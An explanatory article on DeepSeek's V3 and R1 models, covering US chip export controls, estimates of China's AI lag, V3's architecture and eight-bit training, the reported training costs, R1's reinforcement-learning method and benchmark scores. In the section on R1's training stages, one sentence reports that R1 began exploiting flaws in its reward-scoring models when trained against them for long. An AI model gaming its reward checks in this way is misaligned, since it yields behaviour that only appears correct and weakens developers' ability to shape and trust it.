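# DeepSeek R1, US chip export controls and the story of an AI race with China

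## Chip controls and estimates of China's lag before DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial-intelligence company in Hangzhou, released V3, a large language model, in late December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Both came close to the best US models of the time, and DeepSeek reported a low cost for training V3. Both were open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published the trained parameters for anyone to download and run.

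The releases of V3 and R1 drew attention far outside the industry because the United States had spent more than two years restricting the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Some commentators took the models as proof that the restrictions had failed and that China had caught up. Others concluded that the restrictions mattered more than ever. The argument has continued through several changes of US policy, up to a November 2026 rule on Chinese firms that rent computing power abroad. Much of it depends on which chips Chinese firms could legally buy before V3 and how far people then believed China lagged behind the United States. Both are easy to get wrong in hindsight.

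### The rule of October 2022 and the H800

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips at once, and the US company Nvidia designs most of them. The two properties that matter most for training are how fast each chip calculates and how fast it passes data to other chips. The second matters because a training run spreads a single model over many chips, which must keep exchanging results.

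US export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology to listed countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia. Nvidia estimated that up to $400 million of sales that quarter were at risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022).

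A general rule followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored 4,800 or more for computing performance. The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. These thresholds closely matched the A100, whose link ran at 600 gigabytes per second and whose 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second gave it a score of 4,992. The bureau reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, which in practice amounts to a ban.

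BIS justified the rule on military and human rights grounds, writing that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its citizens. The rule also restricted US equipment, and the work of US citizens and companies, for Chinese factories that made advanced memory chips, or logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or better.

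*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes three aims behind this policy and its later versions: to cut China off from advanced AI chips, to stop it from obtaining or making substitutes, and to protect US firms' revenue by leaving less advanced products on sale. The revenue aim partly conflicts with the other two, because any threshold that leaves some chips on sale also gives Nvidia a limit to design new chips around.

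Within months, Nvidia cut the A100's link from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800, according to Tom's Hardware. In 2023 it did the same with the H100 and sold that version as the H800. Reuters reported that the H800's link was about half as fast as the H100's, according to Data Center Dynamics. Nvidia declined to disclose the exact differences but confirmed that the Chinese technology firms Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used the chip. Both products had transfer rates below the limit, as Fortune (2023) noted. This exempted them however fast they calculated, because the BIS controls applied only to chips that met both the link speed and computing performance conditions. The H100 scores 15,832 for computing performance by the National Law Review (2026)'s figures, more than three times the 2022 limit, and Nvidia left the H800's speed on the low-precision arithmetic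 of AI training essentially unchanged.

Observers disagreed about how much the slower link reduced performance. Tom's Hardware expected a significant loss because slower transfers lengthen training. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, judged that the link made almost no difference in real AI work, and estimated that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China. SemiAnalysis's view of performance has held up better. Engineers can arrange a training run so that chips exchange less data, and BIS itself adopted SemiAnalysis's view within a year.

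### The rule of October 2023 and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its revision on 17 October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test because, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it had learned that chips outside the original rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around link speed.

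Two measures replaced it. Total processing performance (TPP), a cleaner definition of the old performance score, is twice a chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, times the bit length of the operation. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added density because a buyer could otherwise have bought enough small chips to equal a restricted one.

A data-centre chip now fell into the strictest tier if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. BIS also created a lower tier for weaker chips that a rich buyer could still use to train large systems. It covered chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Sellers of lower-tier chips could use an exception to the licence requirement if they first notified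 BIS and waited for a 25-day review.

Nvidia again designed a chip to fall just under the limits. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400, and a density of about 2.9, against a limit of 3.2. Neither tier covered it, so Nvidia could sell it in China without notifying anyone.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Chip-to-chip speed | China sale under the 2022 rule | China sale under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
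| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | Above 600 GB/s | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| H800 | About 15,800 | Below 600 GB/s | Free | Needs a licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | Above 600 GB/s | Free | Free |

The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power, which makes it a poor chip for training. It is much better at running a finished model for users, which depends more on fast memory than on calculation, and its memory bandwidth exceeds the H100's. Heim and Huang, two AI policy researchers who wrote about DeepSeek for the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025, saw this as a growing weakness in the rules. Reasoning models produce long chains of text for each answer, and developers also run models to generate training data for the next ones, so work suited to the H20 was becoming more important.

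The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries through which chips might reach China, and to firms headquartered in China, wherever they bought chips. It did not expressly cover remote access, in which a Chinese customer rents time on chips that a foreign company owns and keeps in another country, but BIS asked cloud companies for comments on possible rules.

### Memory, equipment and the AI Diffusion Rule

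The next package came on 2 December 2024, about three weeks before V3, and mostly targeted China's ability to make its own chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it controlled 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 entries to the Entity List of organisations to which US firms may not sell without a licence.

The main addition to the controls was high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack this memory beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep the processor running. Every advanced AI chip needs it, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has estimated that it accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Three firms dominate the supply: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, bought mainly from Samsung. CSIS put the new limit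 at 3.3 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of memory, which allows HBM2, the 2016 generation, under certain conditions and blocks everything newer. The rule covered Samsung and SK Hynix because their factories use US equipment.

As a result, Huawei could no longer buy advanced memory for its own chips, but Nvidia could still sell the H20, which included advanced memory. Heim and Huang asked the government to address this mismatch.

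On 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release and the end of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule kept the presumption of denial for China and mainly dealt with other countries, through which chips could reach China. A group of close allies could buy freely. Most other countries had national quotas, which the law firm Perkins Coie puts at 790 million TPP each, or roughly 50,000 top-end chips. A government could double its quota by an agreement with Washington. A single customer could also buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100-class chips, without a licence.

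Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), large data-centre operators could apply for a general authorisation that required them to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. Operators headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half there.

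BIS controlled models as well as chips for the first time. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more would require authorisation. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model weaker than the best open one. V3 would have fallen below the threshold in any case, since Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that its training took 3.4 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

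The Diffusion Rule had no practical effect on anything DeepSeek had done by then. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply, and it rescinded the rule later that year. The December 2024 controls on memory and equipment were also only weeks old. The 2022 rule, with its H800 exemption, and one year of the tighter rule that followed had shaped Chinese companies' chip supply up to V3.

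### Models, compute and chipmaking

When people say that China is some number of years behind in AI, they may mean its models, its supply of computing power or its ability to manufacture chips. The gap is a different size in each area and changes at a different speed.

The lag between models is the number of months between the first US model to reach a given level of ability and the first Chinese model to reach it. The compute gap is the ratio of the AI computing power available to US firms to that available to Chinese firms. In January 2025, Heim and Huang wrote that Chinese companies were still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while US companies were building centres for hundreds of thousands.

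SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that its foreign competitors use to print the finest circuits. Instead, it makes 7-nanometre chips, including AI chips for Huawei, by running older machines over the same layer several times, a method known as multipatterning. The Taiwanese company TSMC began volume production at 7 nanometres in 2018, and SMIC's 7-nanometre chips became widely known in 2023 through a Huawei phone that used one. That suggests SMIC's factories were about five years behind TSMC's. The US equipment rules of December 2024 were expressly intended to make multipatterning harder.

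A country can be five years behind in chip manufacturing but only months behind in AI models, because its developers may import chips, use chips they have stockpiled or rent capacity abroad. Training methods also improve each year, so the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. A follower can therefore match last year's best model with far less hardware than the leader used, even while the compute gap widens. Chip controls affect the compute gap first, and the lag between models later and less predictably.

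### How far behind people thought China was

Public estimates of China's lag varied widely in 2024. In April, Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai said on the podcast of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that Chinese firms and their models were possibly two years behind those of the leading US companies. He partly blamed the chip controls, but expected existing chip stocks to be enough for training in China over the next year or eighteen months. In May, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt put the US lead in AI as a whole at two or three years, which he called an eternity in his field.

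Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China and later founded the AI company 01.AI, told Reuters in March 2025 that he had previously thought the gap was much shorter, at six to nine months. He said this after R1's release, so hindsight may have shortened his estimate.

Epoch AI later measured the lag using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. On this index, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 months. Even the longest lag is well short of Tsai's two years.

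The estimates differ partly because people counted different things. Tsai and Schmidt were describing an industry's overall position, which includes money, talent and chips as well as test scores. A benchmark index of released models may also make the lag look shorter than it is, because US companies keep some of their best systems private, as Heim and Huang stress, while Chinese companies tend to publish quickly.

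The scores for the early period are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 125.8, with an uncertainty range from 118.6 to 130.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading US model released fifteen months later, in June 2024, has a score of 130.0, which is within that range. A lag estimated from such scores could easily be off by three months or more in either direction, although it would take a much larger error to turn seven months into Schmidt's two or three years.

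How surprising R1 looked depended on which of these numbers a reader had in mind. R1 appeared a little over four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model. To someone who believed the US led by two or three years, that lead seemed to have collapsed. Compared with the lags Epoch AI had recorded, four months was short, at the edge of the earlier range.

### DeepSeek before V3

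Few outsiders had DeepSeek in mind when they made these estimates. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using computer models, and he set up DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's backing. High-Flyer already had a cluster of about 10,000 A100 AI chips, built in 2021 before US rules restricted their sale to China. Heim and Huang describe it as the first cluster of that size in Asia. They suspect that having so many chips early on helped DeepSeek learn to use fewer later, because finding more efficient methods takes many experiments, which themselves require chips.

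DeepSeek first drew attention in China for its prices. In May 2024 it released V2, an open-weight model, and charged 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of one. Within weeks, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had cut their own prices steeply or made some models free. Cheap service is directly connected to chip supply. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies typically use 60 to 80% of their compute to run models for users, so a firm that can serve each request with less hardware gets more out of a limited stock of chips.

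In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, Liang mentioned the common view that China was one or two years behind, but said the real gap was between original work and imitation. He also said he had no plans to raise money in the short term: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

In the same conversation, he said that Chinese developers needed twice the computing power to get the same results. They were also about half as efficient in their use of data, which raised the requirement to four times the computing power. Heim and Huang cite this as an admission of a fourfold compute disadvantage, and many others have repeated it in that form. However, the figure measures how much more compute a Chinese team would need to match a US one, not how many chips either side owned. A chip shortage would multiply the efficiency penalty, so a firm with half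 as many chips as its rival and a fourfold penalty would have an eighth of the rival's effective compute. DeepSeek's engineers could also work on reducing the efficiency penalty themselves, regardless of US policy.

Liang had some reason to stress the shortage, since it gave Chinese firms an excuse for trailing. But he was speaking to a Chinese audience half a year before DeepSeek became famous, and his complaint is consistent with the company's later decision to train V3 on about 2,000 H800s. Nvidia had designed that chip to comply with the 2022 rule, and BIS barred its export to China in October 2023.

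## How DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, and what it cost

DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 further training, so nearly all the computing power behind both models went into V3. Developers usually train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens of text while a training program adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting the next token. In post-training, developers teach the resulting base model to follow instructions, hold a conversation or, as with R1, reason at length. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published alongside V3, explains how DeepSeek made pre-training cheap.

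### V3's design

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters to process each token, whereas a conventional, or dense, model uses all of them. DeepSeek divided much of V3 into many small networks, called experts, and added a router that chooses eight of them for each token at each layer. Of V3's 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion (5.5%) are active for any one token. The computation needed for training depends mainly on the active parameters, while the total limits how much the model can store, so a mixture-of-experts model can be much larger than a dense one that costs the same to train.

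Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as maths or coding, though writers sometimes describe them as specialists. The router learns during training where to send each token, and without correction it tends to overload a few experts and leave the rest idle. Earlier designs discouraged this with a penalty in the training objective, which competed with the goal of predicting text well. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable handicap that rises when the expert receives too many tokens and falls when it receives too few. The load stayed even enough that the system never had to discard a token.

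The mixture-of-experts approach was already several years old. Google used it for machine translation in 2020, the French company Mistral released a language model based on it around the start of 2024, and DeepSeek published its own variant in January 2024. For this reason, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from the Alan Turing Institute in London, concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough.

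DeepSeek also reduced the memory the model needs to process text. To process a new token, a language model draws on all the earlier ones through an operation called attention, which uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. In a long conversation, storing these takes up much of a chip's memory. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had introduced with V2, instead stores one short vector for each token in each layer and expands it into keys and values when the model needs them. This saves the most memory when the model is serving users, which helps explain how DeepSeek could undercut its Chinese competitors on price in 2024.

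A smaller addition, multi-token prediction, trains V3 to predict both the next token and the one after it, so that it learns more from the same text. After training, DeepSeek can remove the module that makes the second prediction or use it to speed up the model's output.

### Getting round the slower links

A mixture-of-experts model needs less calculation but more communication. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over groups of 64 chips in eight servers. Whenever the router chose an expert on another chip, the token's data had to travel there and the result had to come back. DeepSeek found that this exchange took about as much time as the calculation. If each chip had finished calculating before it began exchanging data, it would have spent about half its time waiting.

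The eight H800s in a server exchange data over Nvidia's own connection, NVLink, at about 160 gigabytes per second in practice. Servers exchange data with each other over a general-purpose network, InfiniBand, at 50 gigabytes per second. Of these two links, Nvidia had slowed only NVLink on the H800. InfiniBand is separate equipment, and clusters of unrestricted H100s commonly had similar speeds between servers.

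DeepSeek's main remedy was a schedule called DualPipe. Developers often train a large model as a pipeline, in which each batch of text passes through successive groups of layers on different chips. Chips at the far end sit idle until the first batch reaches them. DualPipe feeds batches in from both ends at once, which shortens the idle periods. It also pairs two batches on each chip, so that the chip calculates for one while it sends data for the other. This takes more memory, because the system has to hold two copies of the parameters.

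To suit the network, DeepSeek also limited the router to sending each token to experts in at most four servers. The token's data crosses the slow network once for each server, and NVLink then forwards it to the right chips inside. DeepSeek's engineers wrote the code that controls this traffic partly in PTX, a language closer to the hardware than Nvidia's usual programming tools. The code needed only 20 of each chip's 132 processing units.

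The restriction on NVLink did affect one common technique, tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the work of a single layer and constantly exchange partial results. DeepSeek avoided this technique by reducing the memory that training needed, partly by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

Some engineers doubted how much of this was new, since supercomputing specialists had optimised communication in similar ways for years. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reported these doubts in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* but thought they missed the main point, that V3 performed extremely well for the computation it used.

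### Eight-bit arithmetic

Most developers at the time trained with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's calculations in the 8-bit format FP8, which in theory doubles a chip's speed and also reduces the data it has to store and move.

Eight bits can represent only a small range of values. The usual solution is to scale a whole table of numbers so that the largest fits, but a single extreme value then pushes the others towards zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an extreme value affects only its own group. Each group held 128 numbers for the signals passing through the network, and a block of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

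The H800 also lost precision when adding up eight-bit products, because it kept only about 14 bits of precision in the running total. In DeepSeek's test on sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the total into a 32-bit format after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router and attention, in higher precision.

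To check the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, similar in size to two versions of V2, on about a trillion tokens each. Their training error stayed within 0.25% of the error of models trained in 16 bits.

### The 5.576 million dollars

DeepSeek reported that V3's training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. It assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

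2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

Spread over 2,048 chips, that is about 1,361 hours each, or 57 days.

At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the same run would have cost $8.4 million. DeepSeek used a rental price even though it trained on its own cluster, which is a reasonable way to value two months' use of equipment that lasts for years. However, a company with $5.6 million could not have made V3 unless it could also rent or buy 2,048 suitable chips.

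DeepSeek wrote in the report that the figure covered only V3's official training and excluded earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. The excluded research includes the tests of eight-bit training. A single test run at the size of V2, which had 21 billion active parameters, used about 4% as much computation as V3's pre-training, and each test needed a 16-bit run for comparison. DeepSeek must have run many other experiments, including some that failed.

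SemiAnalysis noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the US company Anthropic, cost tens of millions of dollars to train, yet Anthropic had raised billions because it also had to pay for experiments, data and staff. Much of the confusion in January 2025 came from comparing DeepSeek's $5.576 million with US companies' entire budgets rather than with the cost of their final training runs. Outside estimates of DeepSeek's total chip count vary widely, but they have no bearing on whether the V3 run took 2.788 million GPU hours.

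### Checking the compute

Outsiders can check the claim, because DeepSeek published V3's size and the amount of text it used for pre-training, 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, needs about twice as many operations. For V3 this gives:

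6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI's estimate is 3.4 × 10^24, which it rates as confident. Its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is 2.1 × 10^25, about six times as much. The GPT-4 estimate is less certain because OpenAI has not published the model's size, so Epoch AI had to work from what is known about the hardware and the length of the run.

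The best comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that the US company Meta released in July 2024, because Meta also published its figures. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, on almost the same amount of text. Llama activates all of its 405 billion parameters, which is also about 11 times the 37 billion that V3 activates. V3 therefore needed fewer GPU-hours almost entirely because it activated fewer parameters. DeepSeek got about as much useful computation from an hour on an H800 as Meta got from an hour on an H100, roughly 1.2 × 10^18 operations, because eight-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling made up for the H800's slower link and the extra traffic.

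The reported hours are also plausible given the speed of the hardware. A commenter under a post by Artemium on the forum LessWrong took the H800's speed as 1.4 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second and assumed that the chips achieved 40% of it. Over 2.8 million hours, that gives 5.6 × 10^24 operations, about 1.7 times the count from V3's size. If the lower count is right, the chips averaged about 23% of that speed, or about 17% of the higher speed that the H800's TPP implies. Neither percentage is surprising, since some of V3's training used slower number formats and the simple formula based on V3's size omits some operations. Nothing in these checks suggests that DeepSeek hid a much larger final run, and the commenter's higher figure is still only about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

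### R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, describes two reasoning models. The experimental one, R1-Zero, is more interesting scientifically.

At the time, developers usually began post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, many of them written by people. DeepSeek skipped that stage for R1-Zero. It trained V3's base model on problems with answers that a computer could check, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. DeepSeek rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections, but not for the quality of the reasoning.

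DeepSeek used an algorithm of its own, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm scores each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model learns nothing from a question it always or never solves, so the problems can't be too easy or too hard. Two other terms limit how far the model can move in one step and how far it can drift from an earlier version of itself.

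The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO doesn't use this second model, so it needs less memory and computation. That is its main advantage, because in a test on a small model, DeepSeek found that PPO came close to GRPO's results after careful tuning.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question, the score reached 86.7%. R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer. It checked its work more often and tried alternative methods, although DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of either. DeepSeek found that words such as "wait", "mistake"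 and "verify" became five to seven times more common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and rose sharply after step 8,000.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no worked examples of reasoning, but people had written many of the problems and reference answers, including about 26,000 questions in mathematics and 17,000 in competitive programming. The base model had also processed a great deal of mathematics and code in pre-training. DeepSeek acknowledged that this allowed the model to generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. It also acknowledged that some web pages in the pre-training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which later featured in disputes over copying. R1-Zero shows that reinforcement learning can bring out and strengthen reasoning in a strong base model without worked examples, but not that a model can learn to reason from nothing.

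The method also requires answers that can be checked automatically. DeepSeek therefore left out mathematical proofs, and it described tasks with no reliable check, such as writing, as an open problem.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same line of reasoning, wrote text that was hard to read, and followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

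To train R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions, keeping those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a more natural style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3's base model on these solutions. Next, it ran a round of reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's, with an added reward for staying in one language.

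DeepSeek used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct worked solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set. The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Since no program can check those qualities, DeepSeek trained separate models to score them. When R1 was trained against the scoring models for long, it began to exploit their flaws, so DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

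DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. AIME and GPQA Diamond (a set of very difficult science questions) measure reasoning, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Stage | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| After the first worked examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
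| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

The later stages mostly made the model usable. R1 does slightly better than R1-Zero in the mathematics competition and worse on the science questions, but it follows instructions far better. DeepSeek also cautioned that R1's conversational, first-person reasoning came mainly from its engineers' choices and should not lead users to think that the model reasons like a person.

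DeepSeek then used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, and released those too. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. It gave people a reasoning model they could run on ordinary computers, while R1 itself needs a server with several high-end chips.

### The 294,000 dollars

The first version of the R1 paper, released in January 2025, gave no training cost. The peer-reviewed version, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in Nature on 17 September 2025 and included a cost table. The table lists 101,000 GPU-hours for training R1-Zero on 512 H800s, 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and 41,000 for training R1. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 hours comes to $294,000.

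News reports gave $294,000 as the cost of training R1. CTV News, for example, compared it with a 2023 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. The two figures are not comparable, because Altman's included pre-training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the $294,000 was in addition to the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had spent on the base model. With V3 included, the total is about $5.87 million, and reinforcement learning accounts for a twentieth of it. The table also omits DeepSeek's trial runs on a smaller model, for which it used its older A100s.

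A low cost for this stage was not unusual in early 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January essay that every company was still spending little on this new kind of reinforcement learning, and that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected the period in which several companies could build good reasoning models to end once the leaders scaled up their spending. By his account, R1 was less remarkable as engineering than V3. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, judged R1-Zero significantly more important than R1 because it had worked without human examples.

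### Scores at release

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December, less than seven weeks before R1 came out on 20 January 2025.

The scores below come from the paper *DeepSeek-R1*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the October 2024 version, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model, is the May 2024 version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and V3 are not reasoning models.

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | o1 | R1 |
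|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths (%) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500, maths problems (%) | 74.6 | 78.3 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, science (%) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 759 | 717 | 1,134 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs (%) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider Polyglot, code editing (%) | 16.0 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
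| SimpleQA, factual recall (%) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming competitions, the subjects with the most automatically checkable problems. It was behind o1 on science questions and code editing, and far behind on factual recall. DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate, and R1 improved on V3 by only seven points on SWE-bench Verified. It scored just below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not use long reasoning.

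Differences of a point or less mean very little. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so R1's lead of 0.6 points over o1 amounts to less than a fifth of one question. DeepSeek also copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of running the model itself, because it found OpenAI's service difficult to access from mainland China. The two companies may therefore have used different prompts and settings.

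Some test questions may also have been in R1's training data. DeepSeek removed any text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or its solution, about six million documents in mathematics alone, but acknowledged that this would not catch paraphrases. The training data ran to July 2024, several months after AIME 2024. However, R1 scored 78.8% on China's 2024 high school olympiad, which was held after that date, about the same as on AIME. Memorised questions therefore probably do not explain much of its mathematical ability.

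Users also rated R1 highly on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers to the same question. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and one of Google's models in the ranking that adjusts for differences in style, such as length and formatting.

### Whether V3 broke the trend

US companies had given only loose figures for what their models cost. According to *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, by the technology analysis firm Creative Strategies, Altman said "It's more than that" when asked whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million, and Amodei said that current models cost about $100 million, with some in training closer to $1 billion. Neither man explained which costs he was counting. Creative Strategies pointed out that renting 30,000 chips at $3 an hour each for 50 days would cost about $108 million, so $100 million could be the cost of a final training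 run alone.

If Altman's $100 million is a minimum, GPT-4 cost at least 18 times as much as V3. According to Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 used about six times as many operations. The remaining factor of three or more must come from V3's cheaper operations, which used newer chips and eight-bit arithmetic, and from any other costs Altman included.

V3 also came out 21 months after GPT-4. A sixfold reduction in compute over that period works out to about 2.8 times a year, and the reduction at equal ability was larger because V3 was the stronger model. Amodei estimated in his January essay that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling by about four times a year, counting better algorithms, engineering and hardware, so V3's reduction relative to GPT-4 looks ordinary.

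V3's saving over newer models is harder to judge. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and rejected the idea that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost US companies billions. He argued that Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, so the trend of falling costs would already make an equally good model three or four times cheaper to train. He also judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet, which he thought was worth roughly another factor of two in cost. A model eight times cheaper than Sonnet would therefore be on trend. V3 would beat that only if Sonnet had cost more than about $45 million, and Amodei said that V3 was "on-trend at best".

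This argument rests on two estimates. One is the rate of four times a year, which Amodei called a guess. A 2020 paper by his team had found a rate of 1.68 times a year for better algorithms, not counting cheaper hardware. At that rate, the expected saving would be only about three times, and V3 would have saved much more than that for any plausible cost of Sonnet. The other is how much weaker V3 was than Sonnet. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 was behind on science questions and real software bugs but ahead on mathematics, competitive programming and code editing. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, as DeepSeek's competitor and an advocate of tighter export controls. Still, he was the person best placed to know Sonnet's cost, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Sonnet's compute, 2.7 × 10^25 operations, is also eight times V3's.

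SemiAnalysis reached a similar view by comparing V3 with GPT-4o. V3 did better on many tests, but GPT-4o had come out in May 2024, and SemiAnalysis was not surprised that a newer model needed less compute.

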